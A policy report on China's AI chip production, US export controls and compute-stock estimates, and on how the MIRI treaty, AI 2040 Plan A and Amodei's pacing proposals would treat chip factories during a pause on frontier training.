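# China's AI chip industry during a pause on frontier AI training

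## Training-only pauses, AI chips and how compute is counted

A training-only pause halts AI training runs above a set size but allows chip production, chip sales and the use of existing AI models to continue. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through thousands of chips for weeks or months. The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Using the finished model to answer users, called inference, also takes chips, often the same ones, so AI chips would still be in use during a pause.

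If the United States and China agreed to a training-only pause, the Taiwanese company TSMC would keep manufacturing Nvidia's chips. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would keep making chips for Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. American officials may worry, and Chinese officials may hope, that a pause would give Chinese factories time to catch up before training resumes.

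Under a training-only pause, both sides would keep adding chips. A wider halt that also stopped chip production would leave the balance of hardware between them unchanged, except as old chips broke down. Published pause proposals differ in how they treat chip factories.

### The parts of an AI chip and how companies make them

Engineers use the word "chip" both for a single piece of silicon, called a die, and for the finished device that holds several. The device's two main components are the logic die, which does the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of ordinary memory dies that stores data and feeds it to the logic die. Both sit on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, which provides a short, wide connection that moves data far faster than a circuit board could. Joining these pieces is called packaging. A single logic die cannot be much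 larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers now put several in one package. Epoch AI gives the example of Nvidia's Blackwell, which has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM.

Several companies share the work. A designer such as Nvidia or Huawei designs the circuit and sends the design to a foundry, a firm that manufactures chips for other companies. The foundry starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and builds the circuit in dozens of layers. For most layers, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto the film (lithography), and adds or etches away material along the pattern. Meanwhile, a memory maker produces its own dies and stacks them into HBM. A packaging plant mounts the working logic dies and the HBM on the interposer, and server makers wire the finished chips together.

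All this takes months, so most of the chips finished during a three-month pause would have started as wafers before it began. A shortage at one step also delays the rest. A firm with plenty of logic dies but no HBM cannot finish any AI chips of this type, and Epoch AI considers HBM the main limit on Huawei's production in 2026.

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology, with a name such as 7 nm or 3 nm. The names no longer match any one measurement on the chip. The important measure is how many transistors fit into a given area, since more transistors can do more calculations. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, and SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million.

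Light with a shorter wavelength can print smaller features on a chip. Advanced deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and the best of them, immersion machines, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres and print much smaller features in one exposure. The Dutch company ASML sells the EUV machines used to make today's densest chips, but it is not allowed to sell them to China. A foundry without EUV can instead use multipatterning, printing one layer in several DUV steps. Each extra step takes time, costs money and adds a chance of defects.

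Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. It drops quickly as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, yield is e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. At a hypothetical rate of 0.2 fatal defects per square centimetre, about 45% of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with about 26% of 665-square-millimetre dies. The logic dies in Huawei's current Ascend 950 are roughly the smaller size, and those in the earlier Ascend 910C are roughly the larger. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason Huawei switched to smaller dies.

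### H100-equivalents

Analysts often compare countries' computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than by number of chips, because one chip may do several times the work of another. One H100e is the peak computing speed of a single Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022.

Epoch AI calculates the figure from total processing performance (TPP), a measure used in the US export rules. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs about 1,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers, which gives about 8,000, so it counts as about half an H100e.

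Huawei's production is much smaller relative to Nvidia's when counted in H100e than when counted in chips. Epoch's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips from Huawei and 5.9 million from Nvidia, a ratio of about one to four. In H100e, the same production is 880,000 and 23 million, a ratio of about one to 26.

The main weakness of H100e is that it measures only a chip's theoretical arithmetic speed and leaves out memory, networking and software. For example, Huawei's Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same logic die, so both have the same H100e rating, but the 950DT moves 4 terabytes of data per second in and out of memory and the 950PR only 1.6. A chip generating a model's answer piece by piece has to read the model from memory repeatedly, and with slow memory it spends much of that time waiting for data.

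H100e totals don't measure networking, which matters most in training, where tens of thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts the bandwidth of Huawei's newest link between chips at less than half that of Nvidia's. But Huawei joins 384 chips into one tightly linked system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and Epoch AI regards this as arguably the area where Huawei competes best.

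Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, is twelve years older than Huawei's CANN. Blablová and Rahman report that developers complain that CANN is unstable and badly documented. Many Chinese teams have responded by using Huawei's Ascend chips for inference and saving their Nvidia chips for training.

On balance, H100e probably overstates what Huawei's chips can do, as Epoch AI acknowledges. During a pause, it could instead miss improvements in their performance. If Huawei's engineers spent two years fixing CANN, China would get more useful work out of the chips it already had, but its H100e total would not change.

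### Stock and output

Compute stock is the total computing power of the AI chips that a country's firms hold or can use on a given date. Compute output is the computing power of the chips produced in a year, which adds to the stock. A country can look much stronger on one measure than on the other.

A country's proportional lead in stock shrinks over time only if its proportional lead in annual output is smaller. Suppose country A has 100 units and produces 50 a year, while country B has 10 and produces 10 a year. A leads by ten to one in stock and five to one in output. After two years A has 200 units and B has 30, so A's lead has shrunk to less than seven to one, although the absolute gap has grown from 90 units to 170. If B instead produces only 2 units a year, it has 14 after two years, and A's lead has grown to more than fourteen to one.

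Chinese firms also import chips and rent them in data centres abroad, which adds to the stock available to them even if Chinese factories produce no more. How much they can get this way depends on export controls.

### Export controls since October 2022

Most of the rules come from the US Commerce Department, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). On 7 October 2022, BIS restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and equipment for making advanced chips. A year later it revised the limits, partly to catch chips that Nvidia had slowed down just enough to stay under the first ones. From 17 November 2023, the licence requirement also covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries in third countries. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered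 Entities* (2026) reports official guidance of 31 May 2026 that this requirement still stands.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the export controls and tightened the controls on chipmaking machines.

Policy on finished chips has changed repeatedly since then. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began to require licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, and by July Nvidia expected to receive them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*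 (2026) loosened the policy further on 15 January 2026. For chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, officials would now judge each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. The rule limits both TPP (below 21,000) and memory bandwidth (below 6,500 gigabytes per second), so it does not rely on arithmetic speed alone. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received.

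By then Beijing was restricting imports too. The first H200s arrived only in August 2026, under China's own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, after sales of $2.4 billion in the previous quarter. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

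The newest American rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and limits Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries' data centres. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes this remote use as a loophole. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies, and it formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

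A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of immersion DUV chipmaking machines to China and the servicing of those already there. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) reports that allies would have 150 days to bring their own rules into line. The Dutch government strongly objects, and The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress against the bill. As of early December 2026, it had not become law.

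### How a pause could shift the balance

A training-only pause lets chip production continue for both the US and China. Stopping a training run does not help SMIC print finer features or give Huawei more high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The pause can shift the hardware balance only through the passage of time, changes in demand or changes in trade terms.

A two-year pause does not by itself give China any extra chips, because it would have made the same chips in 2027 and 2028 anyway. But the pause would stop American companies from spending those two years training better models on their larger stock of chips, and training would resume with the hardware each side had by then. The delay helps China if its relative position in hardware improves over those years, and hurts it if that position gets worse.

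Demand for AI chips might fall, because companies that cannot train models have less reason to buy them. It might also hold up if those companies use the chips to serve users.

Trade terms could change faster than chip production. Washington might loosen its export controls to win China's agreement to a pause, or tighten them if it suspected cheating. Beijing could also increase the mainland's supply by approving imports of the H200s stored in Hong Kong. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so these chips amount to about 600,000 H100e, roughly two-thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

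## What three pause proposals say about chip factories

Published proposals for slowing AI range from a treaty that would put inspectors inside chip factories to a plan that would slow American companies while keeping chipmaking machines out of China. The terms for machines matter most over a long pause, because a factory can keep making chips for many years once its machines are installed.

### The MIRI treaty: factories stay open, but machines need approval

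In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for the United States, China and any country that joins them. The authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) as a threat to human survival. They want to halt progress towards it until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. They write that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

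The draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and smaller runs would need no approval. The upper limit is strict even by 2025 standards. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the draft would ban training it again.

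The draft also bans much of the research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, too little to need approval.

Companies could keep their existing chips and run existing models on them. But within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a facility declared to the treaty's technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to reach the 10^24 limit.

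Article VI of the draft lets factories keep making AI chips as long as inspectors can follow each chip from the production line to a declared data centre. The inspections cover logic dies, HBM, packaging, testing and assembly. If inspectors cannot monitor a factory, it has to stop making AI chips until they can. In China, inspectors would need access to SMIC's production lines and to the plants that make memory for Huawei. The United States would then have a direct count of Chinese output, which outsiders now have to estimate.

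Under the proposed treaty, members can normally buy AI chips from one another, because the technical body starts from a presumption of approval. That presumption doesn't apply to chipmaking equipment. Each transfer of equipment needs the agreement of the treaty's Executive Council, which decides by consensus and at first has only two members, the United States and China. The council has to assess the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or withdraw from the treaty.

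Scher and colleagues treat machines more strictly because AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, while a factory can supply new ones for much longer. They especially worry that a country might join, build up a chip supply chain and then withdraw.

The equipment rule covers transfers within a country as well as between countries, so it would go further than current American export controls. Washington could stop a Chinese toolmaker from delivering a machine to SMIC, and Beijing could do the same to an American toolmaker supplying Intel. Beijing could also stop ASML from delivering an EUV machine to TSMC if the Netherlands and Taiwan had accepted the treaty's terms.

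The draft leaves the definition of equipment for AI chips to an annex. Members may freely trade machines for making other advanced chips, but the same immersion DUV machine can print both phone processors and AI logic dies. A broad definition would therefore let the United States veto most of SMIC's purchases for its advanced production lines. If the definition were narrow, SMIC could buy machines for phone chips and switch them to AI chips later.

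HBM might fall outside the strict rule because it is a component, not a machine. It is also the main limit on Huawei's production, so HBM imports could raise Chinese output sooner than new machines could. The treaty would permit such sales but not require them, so the United States could still block them under its own export controls.

The council may also cap the number of AI chips that factories produce each year, leaving room to replace old chips and expand modestly but not to stockpile. Which country gained would depend on how the cap was worded, and either government could block a cap it disliked. Suppose country A has 100 units of computing power and country B has 10, and a fifth of each country's existing chips wear out every year. If each country may replace the chips it retires and add 5%, A can produce 25 units in the first year and B 2.5, so A keeps ten times as much computing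 power as B. If each may instead produce 10 units a year, both have 50 units after five years, provided B's factories can make that many.

If inspectors could not monitor production or prevent smuggling, Scher and colleagues would consider a ban on all new AI chips. That would largely freeze the hardware gap, but the world would lose the useful work new chips could have done. Inspectors would still have to check that the factories were not making AI chips.

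Scher and colleagues also discuss a more drastic option, dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to respond. It could move much faster if its chips and factories were intact. Scher and colleagues accept that risk to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and rely on inspections and enforcement to contain the risk.

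### Plan A: more computing power, but easy to destroy

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, involves building far more computing power. The group, which also published the earlier scenario *AI 2027*, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the United States and China had not acted, but the two governments reach a deal in 2029, and a pause runs from 2035 to 2040.

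The deal relies on counting chips so that each side can check how much computing power the other has. Authorities track new chips from the factory onwards, and governments declare the data centres that hold them.

In an online discussion of Plan A, one reader said the plan relies mostly on growth in computing power for AI progress, while deliberately holding back better algorithms. The reader added that this makes an unexpected algorithmic breakthrough more dangerous, because much more hardware would be available to exploit it. Another commenter prefers a variant called Plan A*, which would heavily restrict the supply of computing power and let algorithms improve, and thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Chip factories would have to hold back production under Plan A*, rather than expand it as Plan A requires.

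Plan A tries to make this expansion safer by ensuring that governments could destroy the new computing power if the deal broke down. They could choose data centre sites that would be easy to destroy, or require kill switches that disable the chips.

Destroying new chips would tend to favour the country that was ahead when the deal began. Suppose again that country A starts with 100 units and adds 50 a year, while country B starts with 10 and adds 10 a year. After five years, ignoring wear, A's lead has shrunk from ten to one to just under six to one. If the deal then collapses and both countries lose the chips they built under it, A's lead returns to ten to one.

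This effect fades as the original chips wear out. Between the deal in 2029 and the end of the pause in 2040, both countries would probably replace nearly all the chips they started with. If they then lost the new ones, their positions would depend on how fast their factories could make more. A kill switch in a chip doesn't affect the factory that made it, so a deal with destructible chips would still need terms for chipmaking machines.

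Kill switches also raise a problem of trust. American officials would have to believe that a switch in a Huawei chip would work even if Huawei's engineers had secretly tried to defeat it, and Chinese officials would have to believe the same about switches in Nvidia's chips.

The MIRI treaty also allows for remote deactivation, but the technology would take time to develop. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that controls built into chips would need two to five years of development to withstand a government that was secretly cheating, though less secure versions might be ready within months. Adding the controls to existing chips could take another one to two years, even if inspectors already knew where the chips were. A short pause would therefore have to rely mainly on physical inspection and on the location of data centres.

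Plan A's effect on the hardware gap depends heavily on who supplies the chips for China's new data centres. If the US kept its export controls, Huawei and other Chinese firms would have to supply most of the chips. If the US let Nvidia sell freely as part of the deal, China's compute stock could grow much faster, but Chinese chipmakers might lose customers and the revenue that pays for new factories.

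The AI Futures Project would try to slow China down if diplomacy failed. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. The United States should then try hard to negotiate Plan A or Plan S, a longer halt similar to the MIRI treaty. It would resume development only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race. It would then proceed as slowly as it could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down.

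### Amodei's plan: a waiting period and tighter export controls

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The essay outlines American legislation that would slow the leading AI companies without stopping them.

One of its proposals is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. During the wait, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to help make future models more capable. The company could still sell the new model, or train another one with the help of older models. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an earlier essay by Amodei (2026), states that pacing does not mean halting model training. The waiting period is therefore much weaker than a training-only pause, and it places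 no limits on chip factories.

Lifland estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model.

Amodei would also let the government block the training or use of models whose abilities had outgrown their safeguards. He prefers this to limiting companies' computing power for research. In *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, Parekh (2026) points out that a limit on computing power would directly reduce demand for chips, while a rule based on a model's abilities would not.

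Amodei wants both safety cooperation with China and strict export controls. In the September essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei supports three bills in the November essay. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. As introduced, the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the Chip Security Act would require ways to verify where exported chips are.

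These controls are meant to protect the American lead, so that American companies can slow down without falling behind China. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American AI companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. If Lifland's estimate is right and Chinese companies did not slow down too, a two-month delay could use up a third of a six-month lead. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any lead the United States has, so an agreement with China is probably necessary.

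Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported on 7 December that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. A freeze on AI development would not by itself settle whether China could keep buying chipmaking machines, but Amodei's position on export controls suggests he would want those sales to stop.

### Whether an equipment freeze would lock China into second place

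Factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States already have EUV machines, and Chinese foundries do not. If a treaty stopped all new sales of chipmaking equipment, TSMC could keep making dense chips on the machines it has, while SMIC would have to keep relying on multipatterning. The same rule would apply to both sides, but it would preserve the advantage of the countries that already have EUV machines.

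The MIRI treaty could be especially hard for China to accept. China can currently respond to export controls by developing its own chipmaking machines, but under the treaty, a Chinese company would need American consent to supply one to a Chinese factory that makes AI chips.

Chinese officials and researchers have made a similar complaint about export controls. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". It also reports that Xiang Ligang, a Chinese observer of technology policy, said Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while calling for restrictions that would slow China and widen the American lead.

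Those statements are about American export controls, not a treaty that would bind both countries. Still, it is a fairly safe inference that Beijing would object to an equipment clause for the same reason, since a clause that preserved the American lead in chipmaking would have much the same effect as the controls China already opposes. Beijing would also have to agree to the clause.

One reply is that being second in chips matters less when nobody may use them for large training runs. Under the MIRI treaty, Chinese and American companies would face the same limit of 10^24 FLOP, however many chips they had. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead in AI among the drawbacks of their plan. This reply is strongest for an indefinite halt. If Chinese officials expected training to resume in two or five years, they would care a great deal about how many chips each side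 had by then.

Supporters could also point out that the treaty would make it easier for China to buy finished chips. If Washington relaxed its controls to match, China could add Nvidia chips to its stock much faster than SMIC could build new production lines. But China would then depend on a supplier that Washington could cut off. Beijing has already withheld approval for large-scale imports of H200s, which suggests it might not accept the exchange.

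Another reply is that China would give up less than it seems, because it already cannot buy EUV machines. The clause would mainly deprive it of the DUV machines it can still import and the right to equip its factories with Chinese machines. The MATCH Act could block many of those imports even without a treaty, but it could not stop Chinese toolmakers from supplying Chinese factories. The right to use Chinese machines would therefore probably be the hardest part for Beijing to give up.

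Negotiators could soften the terms by letting Chinese toolmakers supply Chinese factories under inspection, having the equipment clause expire when the pause ends, or setting production limits that allow China's share to grow. Each concession would bring back the risk that worries Scher and colleagues. A new production line that helped China catch up during a pause would also let it make more chips if it withdrew, and inspectors could not tell from the machines which purpose the government intended.

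### Three months, two years and five years

Pauses of three months, two years and five years cover much of the range between Amodei's waiting period and the decades that MIRI has in mind. Three months is about the upper end of the waiting period, but unlike the waiting period, a training-only pause would stop large training runs. Two years is the upper end of the extra "year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for safety work. Five years is the length of the pause in Plan A, and Scher and colleagues warn that it might not be enough.

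An equipment clause would hardly affect Chinese output during a three-month pause, because engineers need time to install and test a new machine, and a wafer then takes months to become a finished chip. During a two-year pause, machines delivered early could add to production at existing factories. A five-year pause would be long enough to build and equip a new factory and run it for some time before training resumed.

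## China's compute stock in 2026

How much a pause would help China depends partly on how many chips the country has when the pause begins. Outsiders have to estimate this, because Chinese companies get chips in four ways and publish little about most of them. They import chips legally, buy smuggled ones, buy from Chinese designers such as Huawei, and rent chips in data centres abroad.

The first part of *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by the China-focused newsletter ChinaTalk, puts the total of all four at about 2.8 million H100e. That is about a seventh of the 20 million H100e that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide.

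| Source of chips | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk appears to have calculated the range for the total by adding the four low figures together and the four high figures together. A true 90% range would be narrower, unless all four estimates are wrong in the same direction.

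Legal imports are the most reliable part of the count, because Nvidia and AMD publish their sales. Chinese companies probably bought about 198,000 A100s before the first export controls in October 2022. They then bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, which Nvidia had given slower connections to comply with the rules, and later about 1.5 million H20s. The H20s make up three-quarters of the legally imported chips but slightly less than half of the H100e, because an H20 does only about 15% as much arithmetic as an H100. However, the H20 has fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for inference. A training-only pause would leave inference as the main use for chips, so the H20s would be more valuable than their H100e rating implies.

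Huawei supplied about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e of Chinese-designed chips, and nine smaller designers supplied the rest. The largest of the nine, Alibaba's T-Head, had sold about 470,000 chips, but they came to only about 70,000 H100e. Company reports give a fair idea of how many chips these firms sold, but it is less clear whether the chips perform as advertised.

### Smuggled chips

For 2024, ChinaTalk used an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that smugglers brought roughly 140,000 chips into China. ChinaTalk counted each one as a full H100e, although some were probably older, slower A100s. For 2025, it ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which recalculates the estimate many thousands of times with random values for each uncertain input. The median was initially 240,000 H100e. ChinaTalk raised it by 30%, to 312,000, after news broke of an alleged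 plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a more thorough study, puts the total through the end of 2025 higher, at 660,000 H100e (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million). It estimates the total in two ways. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or went to China illegally, about 300,000 H100e. Adjusting for false or failed cases and for undetected smuggling raises this to about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the likely sales of each, which gives about 700,000.

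The two results are fairly close, but both depend on guesses. For the first, the researchers assumed that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, and they considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up about 90% of the alleged total. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centres. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department is criminally investigating Megaspeed. If the missing chips never reached China, the estimate will have to come down.

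The two studies differ in both the number and type of chips. Epoch AI's figure is about 466,000 chips, and ChinaTalk's is about 378,000. Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in more of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in 2025, and a Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch AI's would add about 200,000 H100e to China's total.

### Chips rented abroad

Rented chips are the largest part of the count and the least certain. ChinaTalk gave each known overseas project a range of possible sizes, then applied a multiplier to account for unreported projects. The largest source of uncertainty is a cluster that Oracle and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, are building in Johor, Malaysia.

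*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The upper figure is all the computing power that cloud companies could rent out after American AI labs take their share. The lower figure comes from reported deals, and King thinks the true number is probably close to it.

In one of those deals, Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That is about 37,500 H100e, and reaching ChinaTalk's estimate would take 27 deals of that size. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a few giant clusters in Southeast Asia.

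Chinese companies can probably use overseas chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data over such distances, but the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with others in the same building, and engineers in Beijing can start and monitor the run remotely. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres.

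The bigger problem with rented chips is that Chinese companies do not control them. Many have contracts for five to seven years, but a foreign government could still order the data centre to stop serving them. Without rented chips, ChinaTalk's total for China falls from 2.8 million to about 1.8 million H100e. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, puts about 75% of the world's AI computing power in the United States. Based on ChinaTalk's world total, that is roughly 15 million H100e, five to six times China's total with rented chips and about eight times its total without them. Google alone had almost 4 million H100e in the chips it designs for itself, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

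For a pause, 1.8 million is the safer starting figure. A dispute serious enough to end an agreement would probably also end the rentals.

### Checking the total

The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the stock from demand instead. It estimates that Chinese AI services keep about 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. If inference chips are busy 55% of the time, these services need about 431,000 H100e. Training needs another 128,000, which brings the total to about 558,000. The article then assumes that only 20% of the chips China has bought are working at any moment, which implies a total stock of 2.8 million H100e.

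The two estimates were compared only after both were finished, and ChinaTalk takes their match as a sign that they may be on the right track. The match is weak evidence, because the demand estimate depends heavily on the assumed share of chips that are working. With 10% working instead of 20%, the estimate would be 5.6 million, and with 30% it would be 1.9 million.

The calculation also seems to allow for idle chips twice, since the 558,000 already includes them. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year, an average of 34,000 H100e running continuously. Adding the 237,000 for inference and dividing by 20% gives only about 1.4 million H100e.

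A reader of ChinaTalk's supply-side article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (one petaflop is 10^15 operations per second). If officials measured speed on 16-bit numbers, this equals about 1.6 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million without rented chips. If they used 8-bit numbers, it equals only about 800,000. The official figure fits the smaller total better than the larger one, but it isn't conclusive until someone establishes how officials counted.

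A follow-up, ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, gives a range of 2.5 to 2.8 million and warns that a single total leaves out important differences between chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that China could make up for weaker chips by using many more of them. That works better for inference than for training. Chinese companies need their best chips for training, and ChinaTalk gives H800s and smuggled Blackwells as examples. Much of China's best training hardware is therefore smuggled or rented overseas, and the United States is trying to stop both.

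These counts mostly describe the end of 2025. Huawei's expected 2026 output of about 880,000 H100e would raise China's stock from 1.8 million to about 2.7 million, not counting this year's imports, smuggled chips and chips from other Chinese designers. But Nvidia's expected 2026 output of about 23 million H100e is larger than the world's stock at the start of the year. China's share of the world total has probably fallen even though its stock has grown by half.

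### Why few H200s reached the mainland

At the start of 2026, legal imports looked likely to be China's largest source of new chips. According to one forecast posted on an online forum, the country would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents during the year. A B300, another Blackwell chip, has roughly the same 8-bit speed as a B200, so this is about 800,000 H100e. Legally imported H200s would make up 60% of that total, or about 480,000 chips. Huawei would supply about a quarter, and the rest would be smuggled chips and Huawei chips made illegally outside China.

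IFP estimated that the cap in the January 2026 US rule would allow exports of 787,000 to 1 million H200s to China. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than 2 million, at about $27,000 each.

Beijing was the main obstacle to H200 sales in China. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that Chinese customs officers were told to block H200s in the same month that Washington cleared them. American officials required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their overseas operations. By early March, Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s, and according to IFP it then paused production and gave the factory capacity to its newer Rubin chips. In April the US commerce secretary confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China.

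The US approved the sale of fewer chips than its rule allowed, but far more than were delivered. ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026) reports that Washington had approved the sale of 272,000 chips by May. In July, Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) reported that more Chinese companies had licences but hardly any chips had arrived.

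Beijing relented slightly during the summer. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000, and officials wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each by November, when Nvidia said it had stopped shipping.

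Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion in its last full quarter would equal about 89,000 H200s at $27,000 each. That is far fewer than the 600,000 reportedly stored in Hong Kong, so Nvidia or its intermediaries may still own most of them. The United States treats Hong Kong as part of China for export controls. If the chips entered under valid American licences, the remaining decision is mainly Beijing's.

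The forecast was therefore much too high for H200s and too low for Huawei chips. Its share for Huawei comes to about 200,000 H100e, less than a quarter of what Epoch AI now expects.

Chinese companies still want foreign chips. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia card that complies with the export rules, according to AsiaOne. If each card were as fast as an H20, the order would provide about 450,000 H100e of compute, more than all the H200s that have reached the mainland combined.

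### How a pause would affect foreign supply

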